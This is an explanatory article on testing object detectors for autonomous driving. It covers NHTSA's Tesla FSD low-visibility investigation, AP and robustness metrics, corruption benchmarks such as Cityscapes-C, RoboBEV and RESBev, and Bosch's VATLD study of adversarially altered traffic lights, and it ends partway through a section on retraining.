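# Evaluating perception models for autonomous driving on semantic-robustness test sets alongside natural accuracy

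## What a detector's accuracy score measures and what it misses

Autonomous vehicles and driver-assistance systems depend on perception models, programs that turn data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the road. The most common kind is the object detector, which takes in sensor data, usually an image, and returns a box around each car, pedestrian or traffic light, with a class and a confidence score. Developers usually judge a detector by its natural accuracy, which is its score on a natural test set of recorded, unaltered images that resemble the training images but weren't used in training. Researchers have added a second kind of test, the semantic-robustness test set, which consists of labelled scenes with changes that a person can name, such as a darker traffic light, a rotated car or a bank of fog. A detector with high natural accuracy can do badly on these scenes,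 which researchers often find by searching for the detector's mistakes.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that perceives the road through cameras alone and needs a supervising driver. NHTSA's opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

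By March 2026 the count stood at nine crashes, still with one death, and the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also records additional crashes, which investigators found in Tesla's answers, where FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. The agency is formally investigating the narrower question of whether FSD detects poor camera visibility and warns the driver in time. By Tesla's own analysis, an update to this warning function might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA wrote that the data "raise concerns" but did not conclude that the system is defective, and it added six recent incidents for study.

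The case was still open in the autumn of 2026. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system detects an object and the greatest distance at which it classifies one, with separate figures for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train and test the software that recognises poor visibility. NHTSA later extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to mid-October and lists neither a recall nor a closure in this case.

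None of the agency's notices gives a natural accuracy for Tesla's detector, so the crashes are not evidence that a detector with a good score failed in these ways. They do show why a regulator would want separate results for each condition. The way evaluators compute a single overall score leaves those results out.

### From boxes to average precision

A detector's box almost never coincides exactly with the box that a human annotator drew, so evaluators need a rule for when the two agree. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

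IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. If a traffic light is 10 pixels wide and 20 high, and the detector returns a box of the right size but 2 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 160 square pixels and together cover 240, so the IoU is 0.67. A 5-pixel shift lowers it to 0.33. The same 5-pixel shift on a car 100 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.90, which is one reason small and distant objects are hard to score well on.

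The evaluator then picks a threshold, often 0.5. A detection is correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true object reaches the threshold, provided that no other detection has already claimed that object. A second box around the same car therefore counts as a false detection. Two fractions follow:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all true objects

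Suppose an image contains three objects and the detector returns four boxes, two of them correct. Precision is 2/4 = 0.50 because two boxes are wrong, and recall is 2/3 ≈ 0.67 because the detector missed one object.

Both numbers depend on which detections the evaluator keeps. Discarding everything below a high confidence usually raises precision, and it can only lower recall or leave it where it was. Average precision (AP) removes the need to choose a cut-off. The evaluator sorts all detections of one class by confidence, over the whole test set, then goes down the list and computes precision and recall at every step. For the four boxes above, with invented confidences, the list looks like this:

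| Rank | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | no | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.70 | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.40 | no | 0.50 | 0.67 |

AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the precisions at the ranks where a correct detection appears, divided by the number of true objects. Here that is (1.00 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.56, since the object the detector missed adds nothing. Some benchmarks smooth the curve first or sample it at fixed recall values, so AP figures are comparable only under the same convention. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes, over several IoU thresholds, or over both.

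AP depends a good deal on the order of the list, and it is higher when the detector gives its correct boxes higher confidence than its false ones. If the false detection at rank 2 had a confidence of 0.60 and so fell to rank 3, the detector would return the same four boxes, with the same overall precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.67, but AP would rise to (1.00 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.67.

However, AP uses confidences only to rank detections, so it can miss a drop in confidence that affects the car. Subtracting 0.35 from every confidence in the table gives 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.05. The ranking is the same, so AP is still 0.56. But a car has to act on some detections and ignore others. If its software ignores everything below 0.5, it kept both correct boxes before the subtraction and keeps only one after it, so recall at that threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

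Fog could plausibly lower a detector's confidence in all its detections without changing their ranking. A tester who computed AP on foggy images alone would then see no loss. Ranking detections from foggy and clear images together would expose some of it, because correct detections in fog would fall below false ones in clear air. The more direct remedy is to report recall and false detections at the threshold the vehicle will use, alongside AP.

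### How rare failures disappear

A detector can also miss every object in a rare condition with little effect on its AP, because those objects are such a small share of the test set. The test part of a public dataset from Bosch has 13,486 labelled traffic lights. If 0.1% of them, about 13, shared some unusual condition, such as a low sun directly behind the light, and the detector missed them all, its recall would be 0.1 percentage points lower than if it had found them, for example 79.9% instead of 80.0%. AP would shift by a similarly small amount.

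Nobody would notice the loss, because a recall of 80% measured on 13,486 objects would have a standard error of about 0.34 points from sampling, more than three times the size of the loss, even if every object were an independent draw. Comparing detectors by recall can even favor the wrong one, since a rival that finds all 13 lights but misses 20 ordinary ones that the first detector finds has the lower recall.

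The 13 objects matter more on the road than in the accuracy score. If the condition is as common there as in the test set, a driver who passes 50 traffic lights a day would meet it about once in twenty days, and a thousand such drivers would meet it about 50 times a day. The detector fails completely in this condition, and its errors are systematic. Random errors do less harm because a car sees the same light again a fraction of a second later and can recover. A light missed because of the sun's position will probably be missed in the next frame too.

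mAP gives a rare class the same weight as a common one, so failing on all bicycles noticeably lowers a detector's score. It doesn't do the same for rare conditions within a class, because annotators usually label an object "traffic light" and not "traffic light against a low sun". Failures in those conditions can therefore have little effect on the score.

An evaluator who knew about the condition could score the 13 objects separately, but 13 is too few to conclude much. Even if the detector found all of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 21% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 such objects without a single miss, and at a frequency of 0.1%, finding 300 means labelling about 300,000 objects. In continuous recordings, the 13 examples may be successive views of one light, which would provide even less evidence. Creating the condition by altering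 scenes that are already labelled takes much less work, but the tester then has to show that the altered scenes fairly represent real ones.

### Changing pixels and changing scenes

Researchers can test a detector's robustness by altering images in two different ways. Older research mostly changes pixels. A colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels is a table of about 2.8 million numbers, and a pixel perturbation adds a small, separately chosen amount to each. The researcher caps the amount, for instance at 8 steps on a 256-level brightness scale, so that the picture looks practically the same to a person. A carefully computed perturbation of this kind can still change a neural network's output completely.

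A semantic change alters something in the scene that a person can name, such as the colour of an object, the lighting, the weather, or the pose or position of a car. A few numbers, like an angle or a fog density, are often enough to describe the change, but it can have a very large effect on pixel values. Halving the brightness of a scene alters almost every number in the table, many of them by far more than 8 steps, yet people would easily recognise the same street at a darker hour.

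The semantic kind is usually more relevant to driving. Low sun occurs every clear morning, and NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as conditions "relatively common during vehicle operation". Cameras produce random noise, but a pattern of millions of coordinated tiny adjustments is unlikely to arise unless someone computes it.

Pixel perturbations have an advantage over semantic changes because they are so small that the original label stays valid more or less automatically. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, in the same place. A semantic change can make the label wrong. Darkening a red light far enough turns it into a light that is off, so a detector that no longer reports red is right and the label is wrong. If a car is moved two metres, its box has to move with it. The requirement that an altered object still be what and where its label says is called label preservation, and the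 quality of a semantic test depends on how carefully its makers ensure it.

### Searching for failures

Once a few numbers describe a change, a tester can look for the settings at which the detector breaks down. Write x for the original scene and θ for the list of numbers, with θ = 0 meaning no change. Write τ(x, θ) for the altered scene and f for the detector. The search problem is then:

find the θ with the smallest size ‖θ‖ such that f(τ(x, θ)) is wrong, where θ lies in the permitted range Θ

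The goal of the search is to find the smallest change to the scene that causes the detector to make an error. The range Θ limits the search to changes that leave the label valid and the scene believable. An input found by this search is an adversarial example.

Finding the smallest change that makes a detector fail is simple when only one parameter varies. Suppose a tester dims a traffic light by a fraction θ, and the detector's confidence in the light is 0.90 with no dimming, 0.70 at θ = 0.2, 0.52 at θ = 0.4 and 0.45 at θ = 0.5. If the car ignores detections with confidence below 0.5 and confidence falls steadily as θ rises, the smallest failing change lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and the tester can locate it to any precision by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. Ten parameters with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, which is too many to try, so practical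 searches use the detector's outputs, or the gradient of its error, to choose what to try next.

The formula leaves three choices to the tester, and each can affect the results. The tester must define "wrong", because a detector can miss an object, misplace it, give it the wrong class or report one that is not there. Finding the "smallest" change requires a common scale, and there is no natural rule for how many degrees of rotation equal a 10% loss of brightness. The tester must also set the limits of Θ, and limits that are too wide will produce failures under conditions that would not occur on a road. Even after these choices are made, a search may find a failing change but miss a smaller one. If it finds none, the detector may be robust or the search may have been poor.

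In average-case testing, the tester picks changes without regard to the detector, for example by drawing sun angles at random, and reports the mean result. In worst-case testing, the tester searches for the most damaging change to each scene and reports the detector's accuracy under the changes found. Suppose 100 scenes are each rendered with 20 sun positions, and a detector is right at every position in 40 scenes but fails at exactly one position in each of the other 60. It is right in 1,940 of 2,000 images, so its average-case accuracy is 97%. Its worst-case accuracy is 40%, because it is right at every position in only 40 of the 100 scenes.

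Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 97% predicts performance on the road only if the sun is equally likely to be in each of the 20 positions. Testers seldom have measured frequencies, so an average-case score usually relies on a guess about how often each condition occurs. Natural accuracy is also an average, taken over whatever conditions the recording cars happened to meet. The 40% doesn't depend on these frequencies, so it doesn't measure how often the detector will fail, and it would be a mistake to read it as "fails 60% of the time".

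In detector testing, "adversarial" means that the tester uses the detector's own behaviour to guide a search for its mistakes. The term comes from security research, where somebody really is trying to defeat the system, and it still suggests a person with a laser pointer or a sticker. But the search may find an ordinary car at an ordinary angle under a low sun, with no attacker involved. The scenes it finds also depend on the detector that guided it, called the base detector. If a test set consists only of scenes on which the base detector failed, that detector's adversarial accuracy, meaning its score on the set, will be close to zero by construction. A different detector may pass many of the same scenes without being any better on the road.

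## Simulated weather and camera faults: Cityscapes-C and its successors

A test set doesn't depend on a base detector if its makers choose the changes in advance and apply them to every image. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a set for driving, Cityscapes-C, which adds computed fog, snow, noise and blur to already labelled street photographs. Cityscapes-C measures average-case robustness. Two later benchmarks, DetecBench and RoboBEV, keep much of its design.

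### How Cityscapes-C alters its images

Cityscapes is a public dataset of street scenes. Michaelis and colleagues applied 15 types of change, called corruptions, to its validation images, which detectors don't train on. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had devised these corruptions for ImageNet-C, a test of image classifiers.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
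| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type comes at five severity levels, which are fixed settings such as fog density, so one photograph yields 75 altered ones.

Researchers can reuse the original boxes for the corrupted images because a corruption changes how the street looks but leaves the objects where they were. Elastic distortion is a partial exception, since it stretches small regions of the picture and may shift an object's edge by a few pixels, which matters for a small box. Thick fog raises a different problem because it can hide a distant pedestrian altogether. The label is still correct for the street, but no detector could find the pedestrian in the image, so a perfect score is probably impossible at high severities.

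Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, had an AP of 36.4 out of 100 on the clean Cityscapes images and averaged 12.2 on the corrupted ones. The related Mask R-CNN fell from 37.5 to 11.7, so it had higher natural accuracy but did slightly worse under corruption, although gaps of about a point could be chance. Faster R-CNN kept half of its AP on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs scored the same way, compared with a third on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

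How much a corruption changes the pixels poorly predicts how much it hurts a model's performance. On a companion set made from PASCAL VOC, another collection of everyday photographs, corruptions with larger pixel changes tended to do slightly less harm. Fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave its local structure intact, whereas impulse noise alters only a few pixels and causes a drastic loss in performance.

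### The mean score and the ratio

Michaelis and colleagues summarise the results in two scores, mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC):

mPC = mean AP over all 15 corruptions and 5 severities

rPC = mPC / AP on clean images

For Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, mPC is 12.2 and rPC is 12.2 / 36.4, or about a third. mPC weights every corruption equally, so the seven noise and blur types make up almost half of it and the four weather types about a quarter.

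The ratio is easy to misread, as two invented detectors show:

| Condition | AP of detector A | AP of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | 20 |
| Fog | 26 | 16 |
| Snow | 14 | 11 |
| Motion blur | 20 | 12 |
| Mean of the three corruptions | 20 | 13 |
| Ratio to clean | 50% | 65% |

Detector B has the better ratio but the lower AP in every row above the ratio. It loses a smaller share of its AP because its clean AP is lower. A developer could raise a detector's ratio by making it worse on clean images and changing nothing else. Michaelis and colleagues therefore rank detectors by mPC and ask for clean AP and rPC to be reported alongside it.

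### Training on stylised images

Michaelis and colleagues also looked for a way to reduce the losses without showing the detector any of the test corruptions. They used a style-transfer program, which repaints a photograph with the texture of a randomly chosen painting and keeps its content. A detector that trains on such pictures can't rely much on surface texture and has to make more use of shape. They trained Faster R-CNN on the original Cityscapes images, on stylised versions, and on both together:

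| Training images | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Stylised | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

Training on both ordinary and stylised images raised mPC by 41% and lowered clean AP by 0.1 points. Training on stylised images alone gave the best rPC, the ratio of corrupted to clean AP, but that detector did worse on both clean and corrupted images than the one trained on both kinds. The ratio was even more misleading on COCO. The detector trained only on stylised images had an rPC of 65.6%, against 50.2% for ordinary training, yet its AP was lower on clean images (21.5 against 36.3) and on corrupted ones (14.1 against 18.2).

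The combined training also helped on Foggy Cityscapes, a separate set with more realistic simulated fog. In the thickest fog, AP rose from 18.7 to 26.2, still 10 points below the clean score. Gains in real snow and at night were about a point or less. How well simulated corruptions predict real failures is a separate question.

### When the training images resemble the test

Developers who use Cityscapes-C are not allowed to train on any of its 15 corruptions. The corruptions stand in for unforeseen conditions, and a detector trained on the benchmark's snow could score well on that snow without being able to handle conditions it hasn't seen. Michaelis and colleagues supply four other corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

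Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training isn't enough, however. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained image classifiers with various augmentations, which are altered copies of the training images, and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Colour changes brought no gain over training without augmentation. Geometric changes brought a large gain, and some of them, such as laying shifted copies of an image over one another, produce images that look a lot like blur.

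Mintun and colleagues then compared 512 combinations of augmentations and measured how close each one's nearest sample came to each corruption, using a neural network's internal features. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the classifier's error was above 0.6. Images similar to a corruption could lower the error even when they made up a very small share of the training data.

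To see how much of the reported progress depended on such resemblance, they built a second test from ten corruptions that look unlike those of ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a classifier with ordinary training found both tests about equally hard. The table gives error rates, so lower is better:

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
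| Stylised images added | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Patches of Gaussian noise | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (blends of common changes) | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Training with noise patches cut the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the dissimilar corruptions. For stylised images, the gain shrank from 5.7 points to 1.9. The 41% improvement on Cityscapes-C may therefore overstate how much stylised training helps against an arbitrary new condition. This is uncertain because Mintun and colleagues tested classifiers, not detectors. They also suspect that the gain from stylised images shrank for a different reason, since these images don't look like any of the corruptions. Stylised training may mainly help against fine-grained disturbances, which are less common in the new test.

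Mintun and colleagues recommend holding out a set of corruptions unlike those used for development. They note that the tuning corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C don't serve this purpose because they resemble the test corruptions. Cityscapes-C has the same weakness, as speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble its own noise and blur types.

Training on web data makes it harder to keep test corruptions out of the training set. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that image collections from the web already contain blur and compression artefacts, so a high score on ImageNet-C may only reflect exposure to them. The same doubt applies to any detector built on a network trained on such a collection, even if its developer never deliberately added corruptions.

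### DetecBench: 61 detectors

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) introduced DetecBench, the widest recent comparison. It covers 61 detectors on COCO and PASCAL VOC, so most of its images are not driving scenes. It uses the 15 older corruptions and eight from a newer set, some of which take scene depth into account.

The main score is a detector's lowest mAP across the corruptions at severity 3. A detector that scores 35 under all but one corruption and 2 under the other therefore gets a 2. This is the worst case only within a fixed list of corruptions, and a search might find something worse.

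The detectors' natural accuracy correlated strongly with their minimum scores across corruptions. But every minimum was very low, because all the detectors failed almost completely on a few corruptions, including motion blur and fog from the newer set. They performed reasonably under most other corruptions, though clearly worse than on clean images. Natural accuracy is therefore useful for choosing among detectors, but even the best of them can fail badly in a particular condition.

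Much of the difference between detectors came from the backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features. Transformer backbones, which use attention to relate distant parts of an image, were more robust than convolutional ones other than ConvNeXt-B. The detector DINO did relatively well with a large transformer backbone but very poorly with ResNet-50, an older convolutional one. The number of parameters mattered only moderately. Michaelis and colleagues had found a similar pattern on COCO in 2019. A stronger backbone raised the rPC of Faster R-CNN from 50.2% to 56.6%, while more elaborate later stages left it near 50%.

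In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the newer fast detectors YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR all lose mAP steadily on COCO as severity rises. The losses can also differ by class. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), several detectors were trained only on clear daytime driving scenes. Their results in fog, rain, snow and darkness fell most for buses and were comparatively stable for cars.

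### RoboBEV: several cameras at once

A bird's-eye-view (BEV) detector combines images from cameras around the vehicle into one top-down representation of the surroundings and returns three-dimensional boxes around objects. In *RoboBEV*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested 26 such models on validation images from nuScenes, a six-camera driving dataset, after applying eight corruptions at three severities. DETR3D is their reference model, and the last column below gives the share of its clean score that it kept on average.

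| Corruption | Easy / moderate / hard | Share DETR3D kept |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | level 2 / 4 / 5 | 95% |
| Darkness | level 2 / 3 / 4 | 66% |
| Fog | level 2 / 4 / 5 | 93% |
| Snow | level 1 / 2 / 3 | 45% |
| Motion blur | level 2 / 4 / 5 | 63% |
| Fewer colours | level 1 / 2 / 3 | 75% |
| Camera crash | 2 / 4 / 5 cameras lost | 68% |
| Frame lost | each camera drops out with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 5/6 | 62% |

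The levels refer to ImageNet-C's five-step scale. In a camera crash, the same cameras stay dark throughout, while in frame loss each camera drops frames independently, so the affected cameras change from moment to moment. Xie and colleagues chose severities that avoid drastic drops in performance, which would have made the models hard to compare. The shares in the table therefore depend on these settings and are not evidence that real fog is nearly harmless.

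The underlying score is the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines mAP with errors in an object's position, size, orientation, speed and attributes. Xie and colleagues report a ratio to the clean score, built like rPC, and a corruption error relative to DETR3D:

corruption error = sum of (1 − NDS) for the model / sum of (1 − NDS) for DETR3D

The sums run over the three severities, and the final figure is the mean over the eight corruptions. If a model scores 0.37 at every severity of a corruption and DETR3D scores 0.30, the model's error on that corruption is 0.63 / 0.70 = 90%.

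Models with better clean scores generally had better corrupted scores, but there were large exceptions. Sparse4D had a clean NDS of 0.54 against 0.42 for DETR3D, but its corruption error was 100.01%, so its whole advantage disappeared under corruption. A single-frame version of BEVFormer had the best ratio of corrupted to clean score, 77%, but its clean NDS was only 0.26 and its corruption error was 114%. Results for single conditions varied even more. In the dark, one version of BEVerse kept about 13% of its clean score of 0.47, or roughly 0.06, while DETR3D reached about 0.28.

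Xie and colleagues also found that test data had leaked into the training of two models. Both started from a network trained on the nuScenes validation images, which RoboBEV uses to make its test. The researchers retrained both models from a different starting point. An extended study, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), covers 33 models and again reports a strong correlation between clean and corrupted performance.

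### RESBev: a repair module tested on new corruptions

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapted the RoboBEV protocol to test a module that repairs a detector's bird's-eye view (BEV). The module uses the previous view and the car's own motion to predict what the current view should contain. It then extracts information that fits the prediction from the damaged current view, and a learned weight sets how much of it to add. The module still needs the current images because a prediction from the past can't include a car that has just driven into the scene.

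The module trained on fog, brightness, lost frames and two kinds of optimised pixel disturbance. Zhuo and colleagues then tested it on these five and on five others. The table leaves out the optimised disturbances and gives NDS out of 100 for BEVFormer, averaged over three severities:

| Condition | Used in training | BEVFormer | BEVFormer with RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 51.8 | 53.3 |
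| Fog | yes | 34.8 | 51.4 |
| Brightness | yes | 40.3 | 52.0 |
| Frame lost | yes | 35.8 | 51.8 |
| Snow | no | 30.2 | 50.9 |
| Darkness | no | 26.7 | 51.3 |
| Camera crash | no | 29.8 | 51.2 |
| Noise | no | 30.0 | 50.9 |

With the optimised disturbances included, the average rose from 33.8 to 51.1 on the five types used in training and from 27.9 to 50.8 on the other five. Clean performance also improved slightly.

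Some of the held-out corruptions, however, are close to the training ones. Zhuo and colleagues simulate both brightness and darkness by multiplying pixel values, by 1.3 to 2.2 for brightness and by 0.85 to 0.3 for darkness. Lost frames and crashed cameras both remove the true images from some of the six cameras. Given what Mintun and colleagues found, the results for darkness and camera crashes are weaker evidence of robustness to unforeseen conditions than they first appear. Snow has no obvious counterpart in the training set, and the gain there was still about 21 points.

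A module that relies on the previous moment might also fail when the disturbance lasts. Zhuo and colleagues tested this with a different model, LSS, on marking the area that vehicles occupy. After 50 consecutive steps in fog, the IoU had fallen only from 28.4 to 27.9.

The RESBev figures can't be compared with those from RoboBEV, because Zhuo and colleagues used their own severity settings. BEVFormer without the module has almost the same clean score in both studies, but in snow it scores about 19 out of 100 in RoboBEV and 30 in RESBev. In fog it scores about 41 in RoboBEV and 35 in RESBev.

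## Altered traffic lights: Bosch's VATLD study

The makers of Cityscapes-C and RoboBEV chose how to corrupt the data beforehand. A tester can instead alter a single object and use the detector's responses to guide the change. Gou, Zou and colleagues did this for traffic lights in *VATLD* (2020), working with Bosch, a German engineering company that supplies carmakers. VATLD is a visual analytics system, software for exploring a large dataset through linked charts and pictures. The researchers worked on it for about a year with four specialists from a Bosch department that tests automated-driving functions, and the department adopted the system. The paper reports natural and adversarial accuracy for the same detectors and breaks both down by the colour of the light, so readers can see results that the overall scores combine.

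### The lights and the detector

The lights come from the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset, which Behrendt, Novak and Botros introduced in *A Deep Learning Approach to Traffic Lights* (2017). Its training images come mainly from El Camino Real, a main road in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its test images are consecutive video frames from University Avenue in Palo Alto. The two sets don't overlap in place or time. The lights are small, with a median width of 8.5 pixels in the test set.

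| Colour | Training lights | Test lights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 5,422 | 7,569 |
| Red | 4,164 | 5,321 |
| Yellow | 444 | 154 |
| Off | 726 | 449 |

These counts combine arrows and round lights of the same colour. The test counts add up to 13,493, seven more than in Bosch's current record of the dataset. Many of the "off" lights were working. Traffic lights flicker at a different rate from the camera's, so a lit lamp can look dark for several frames, and the annotators labelled what each frame showed.

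The base detector is an SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector), which predicts boxes and class confidences over grids of several sizes in one pass through the image. Its overall AP on the natural test set is 0.478 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while another SSD scores 0.41 on Bosch's public scoreboard for the dataset. Gou and colleagues called their result state of the art in 2020, but *TLD-READY* (2024) cites a later detector that reached 0.665 on the same dataset. The 0.478 and 0.665 figures may not average the classes in the same way.

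### Describing a light with 32 numbers

The researchers wanted to alter traffic lights in ways a person can name, so they first needed a short description of each light. They cut 10,683 usable lights out of the training images and scaled each one to 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values. They then trained a β-VAE, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each image into 32 numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. If training goes well, each number controls one trait, such as colour, darkness or background, and changing the number changes that trait in the rebuilt image.

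Training minimises a sum of four penalties:

loss = pixel error + 100 × |KL − C| + 4 × colour error + feature error

The pixel error is the squared difference between the original picture and the rebuilt one. KL measures how far the 32-number descriptions depart from independent, bell-shaped random numbers. Keeping it near a target C, which rises to 20 during training, limits how much information the description can carry and encourages the network to give each trait its own number. Gou and colleagues added the other two penalties, which help make the rebuilt lights realistic. Both use a separate classifier that they trained to recognise the colour of a light. The colour error is large when this classifier gets the colour of the rebuilt light wrong, and the feature error compares the classifier's internal features for the original and rebuilt pictures.

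*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) explains that the pressure that separates the traits also restricts the information that gets through, so the rebuilt image loses detail. Training doesn't assign a meaning to each number, so the specialists had to work out the meanings by looking at lights with low, middling and high values. Dimension 4 turned out to track darkness. The separation is imperfect, however, because dimension 7 mixes colour with brightness. It has bright red lights at its low end and lights of ambiguous colour in the middle.

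### A search that only queries the detector

The search starts from a light that the detector finds and looks for a small shift in the 32 numbers that makes the detector miss it:

1. The encoder turns the light into its 32 numbers.
2. The program makes 512 copies of these numbers and adds small random nudges to each copy.
3. The decoder turns each copy into a picture. The program puts the picture back into the original scene and records the detector's confidence in the light.
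4. From the 512 confidences, the program estimates which combination of changes lowers the confidence fastest.
5. The program shifts the original numbers a little in that direction, rebuilds the light and tests it in its scene. It repeats this step until the confidence falls below 0.5 or it has taken 500 steps.

The score is the highest confidence among the detector's boxes that overlap the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5. If no box meets this threshold, the score is zero, so a badly misplaced box counts as a miss. The paper's definition ignores colour, so a green light that the detector reports as red does not count as a failure in the search.

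Step 4 estimates a gradient, which is a list of 32 values that give the change in confidence for a small change in each trait. Someone with access to the inside of the network could compute it directly. Gou and colleagues wanted a method that works on any detector, including one whose parameters the tester can't see, so they estimated the gradient from the detector's outputs alone. An invented example with two traits and four copies shows how this works:

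| Copy | Darkness nudge | Rotation nudge | Confidence | Difference from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0.64 | −0.11 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 0.86 | +0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0.90 | +0.15 |

For each trait, the program multiplies every nudge by the difference in the last column and takes the mean. The result is −0.13 for darkness and −0.02 for rotation, so darkening the light lowers the confidence much more than turning it does, and the search will mostly darken it. (The real program also divides the differences by their standard deviation, which changes the scale but not the direction.) With 32 traits and random nudges, four copies would give a very noisy estimate, so the real program uses 512. This technique is called natural evolution strategies. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) used it to fool image classifiers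 and found that it takes far fewer queries than the usual way of estimating a gradient, which varies the inputs one by one.

The published algorithm estimates the gradient once per light and then keeps moving in the same direction, so it needs at most about a thousand runs of the detector for each light. The search follows a straight path until some trait reaches its limit, so it can miss a smaller change in another direction.

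The limit, or budget, is two standard deviations for each trait, measured over the lights in the dataset, and is meant to keep the altered lights realistic. Two standard deviations is moderately unusual for a single trait, but because the budget applies to each trait separately, a light can be unusual in twenty traits at once and may not resemble anything on a road.

The base detector found 7,286 of the training lights with enough confidence to be worth attacking. The search succeeded on 6,830 of them, or 93.7%. It skipped the roughly 3,400 lights that the detector already missed, so the adversarial examples contain none of the detector's ordinary failures.

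The 93.7% may overstate how sensitive the detector is to colour or darkness. Even before the search changes any trait, a rebuilt light is blurrier than the original, and the program has cut it out and blended it back in. Some lights may have fallen below 0.5 for these reasons alone. Gou and colleagues don't report how often the detector misses lights that were rebuilt without any shift, which would have been a useful baseline.

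They also don't describe any check that an altered light still matches its label. The labelled position stays correct because the new light goes exactly where the old one was, but the labelled colour may not, since the search often pushes lights towards ambiguous colours. The colour penalty trains the decoder to preserve the colour of unaltered lights but doesn't cover altered ones.

### The semantic robustness score

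The search also yields a robustness score for each light, based on how far the traits had to move before the detector failed:

robustness of a light = sum over 32 traits of (size of shift / standard deviation) / (2 × 32)

The 2 is the budget, so the score runs from 0 to 1. A light gets a 1 if the search couldn't make the detector fail on it. A detector's score is the mean over all the lights.

If the detector loses a light after all 32 traits have shifted by half a standard deviation, the shifts sum to 16 and the score is 16 / 64 = 0.25. If it loses another light after one trait has shifted by the full two standard deviations and the other 31 haven't changed, the score is only 2 / 64 = 0.03, although the detector withstood a far larger change in the one trait that mattered. The score therefore rates a light as more fragile when one extreme change hides it than when slight changes to every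 trait do, and a tester may disagree with that ranking.

The scores also tend to be too high, because the search can miss smaller shifts. Gou and colleagues use the score mainly to locate weak spots. When they compare detectors before and after retraining, they report AP on the altered lights but no robustness scores.

### What the specialists found

VATLD places similar lights close together on a map. It groups neighbours into tiles and colours each tile by the detector's confidence or by the robustness score. When a user selects a region with poor results, the program ranks the 32 traits by how well they separate the selected lights from the rest. The specialists could use this ranking to describe a cluster of failures.

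On the natural test set, the detector did worse on red lights than on green ones, and one cluster of failures contained red lights that looked clear and bright. The specialists wanted to know why the detector struggled with lights that a person can easily see. The ranking pointed to dimensions 7 and 13. The test set had a much larger share of its lights at the bright end of both dimensions than the training set did, so the detector had seen few very bright red lights during training. A second cluster contained yellow lights, which are also rare in the training data.

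The detector had low confidence in dark lights of ambiguous colour, even those it was trained on, although the training set contained plenty of them. These lights were also the least robust, and the search usually made the detector fail on them by making their colour more ambiguous. When the specialists looked at the original scenes, they found that many of these lights were far away, in the shadow of a building or tree, or partly hidden.

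The same tools revealed errors in the data. Some high-confidence "false" detections were real traffic lights that the annotators had not labeled. Medium-confidence detections with no matching label included pedestrian signals and the rear lights of cars.

### Three ways of retraining

From these findings the specialists developed three ways of retraining the base detector, each of which adds altered lights to the original training data.

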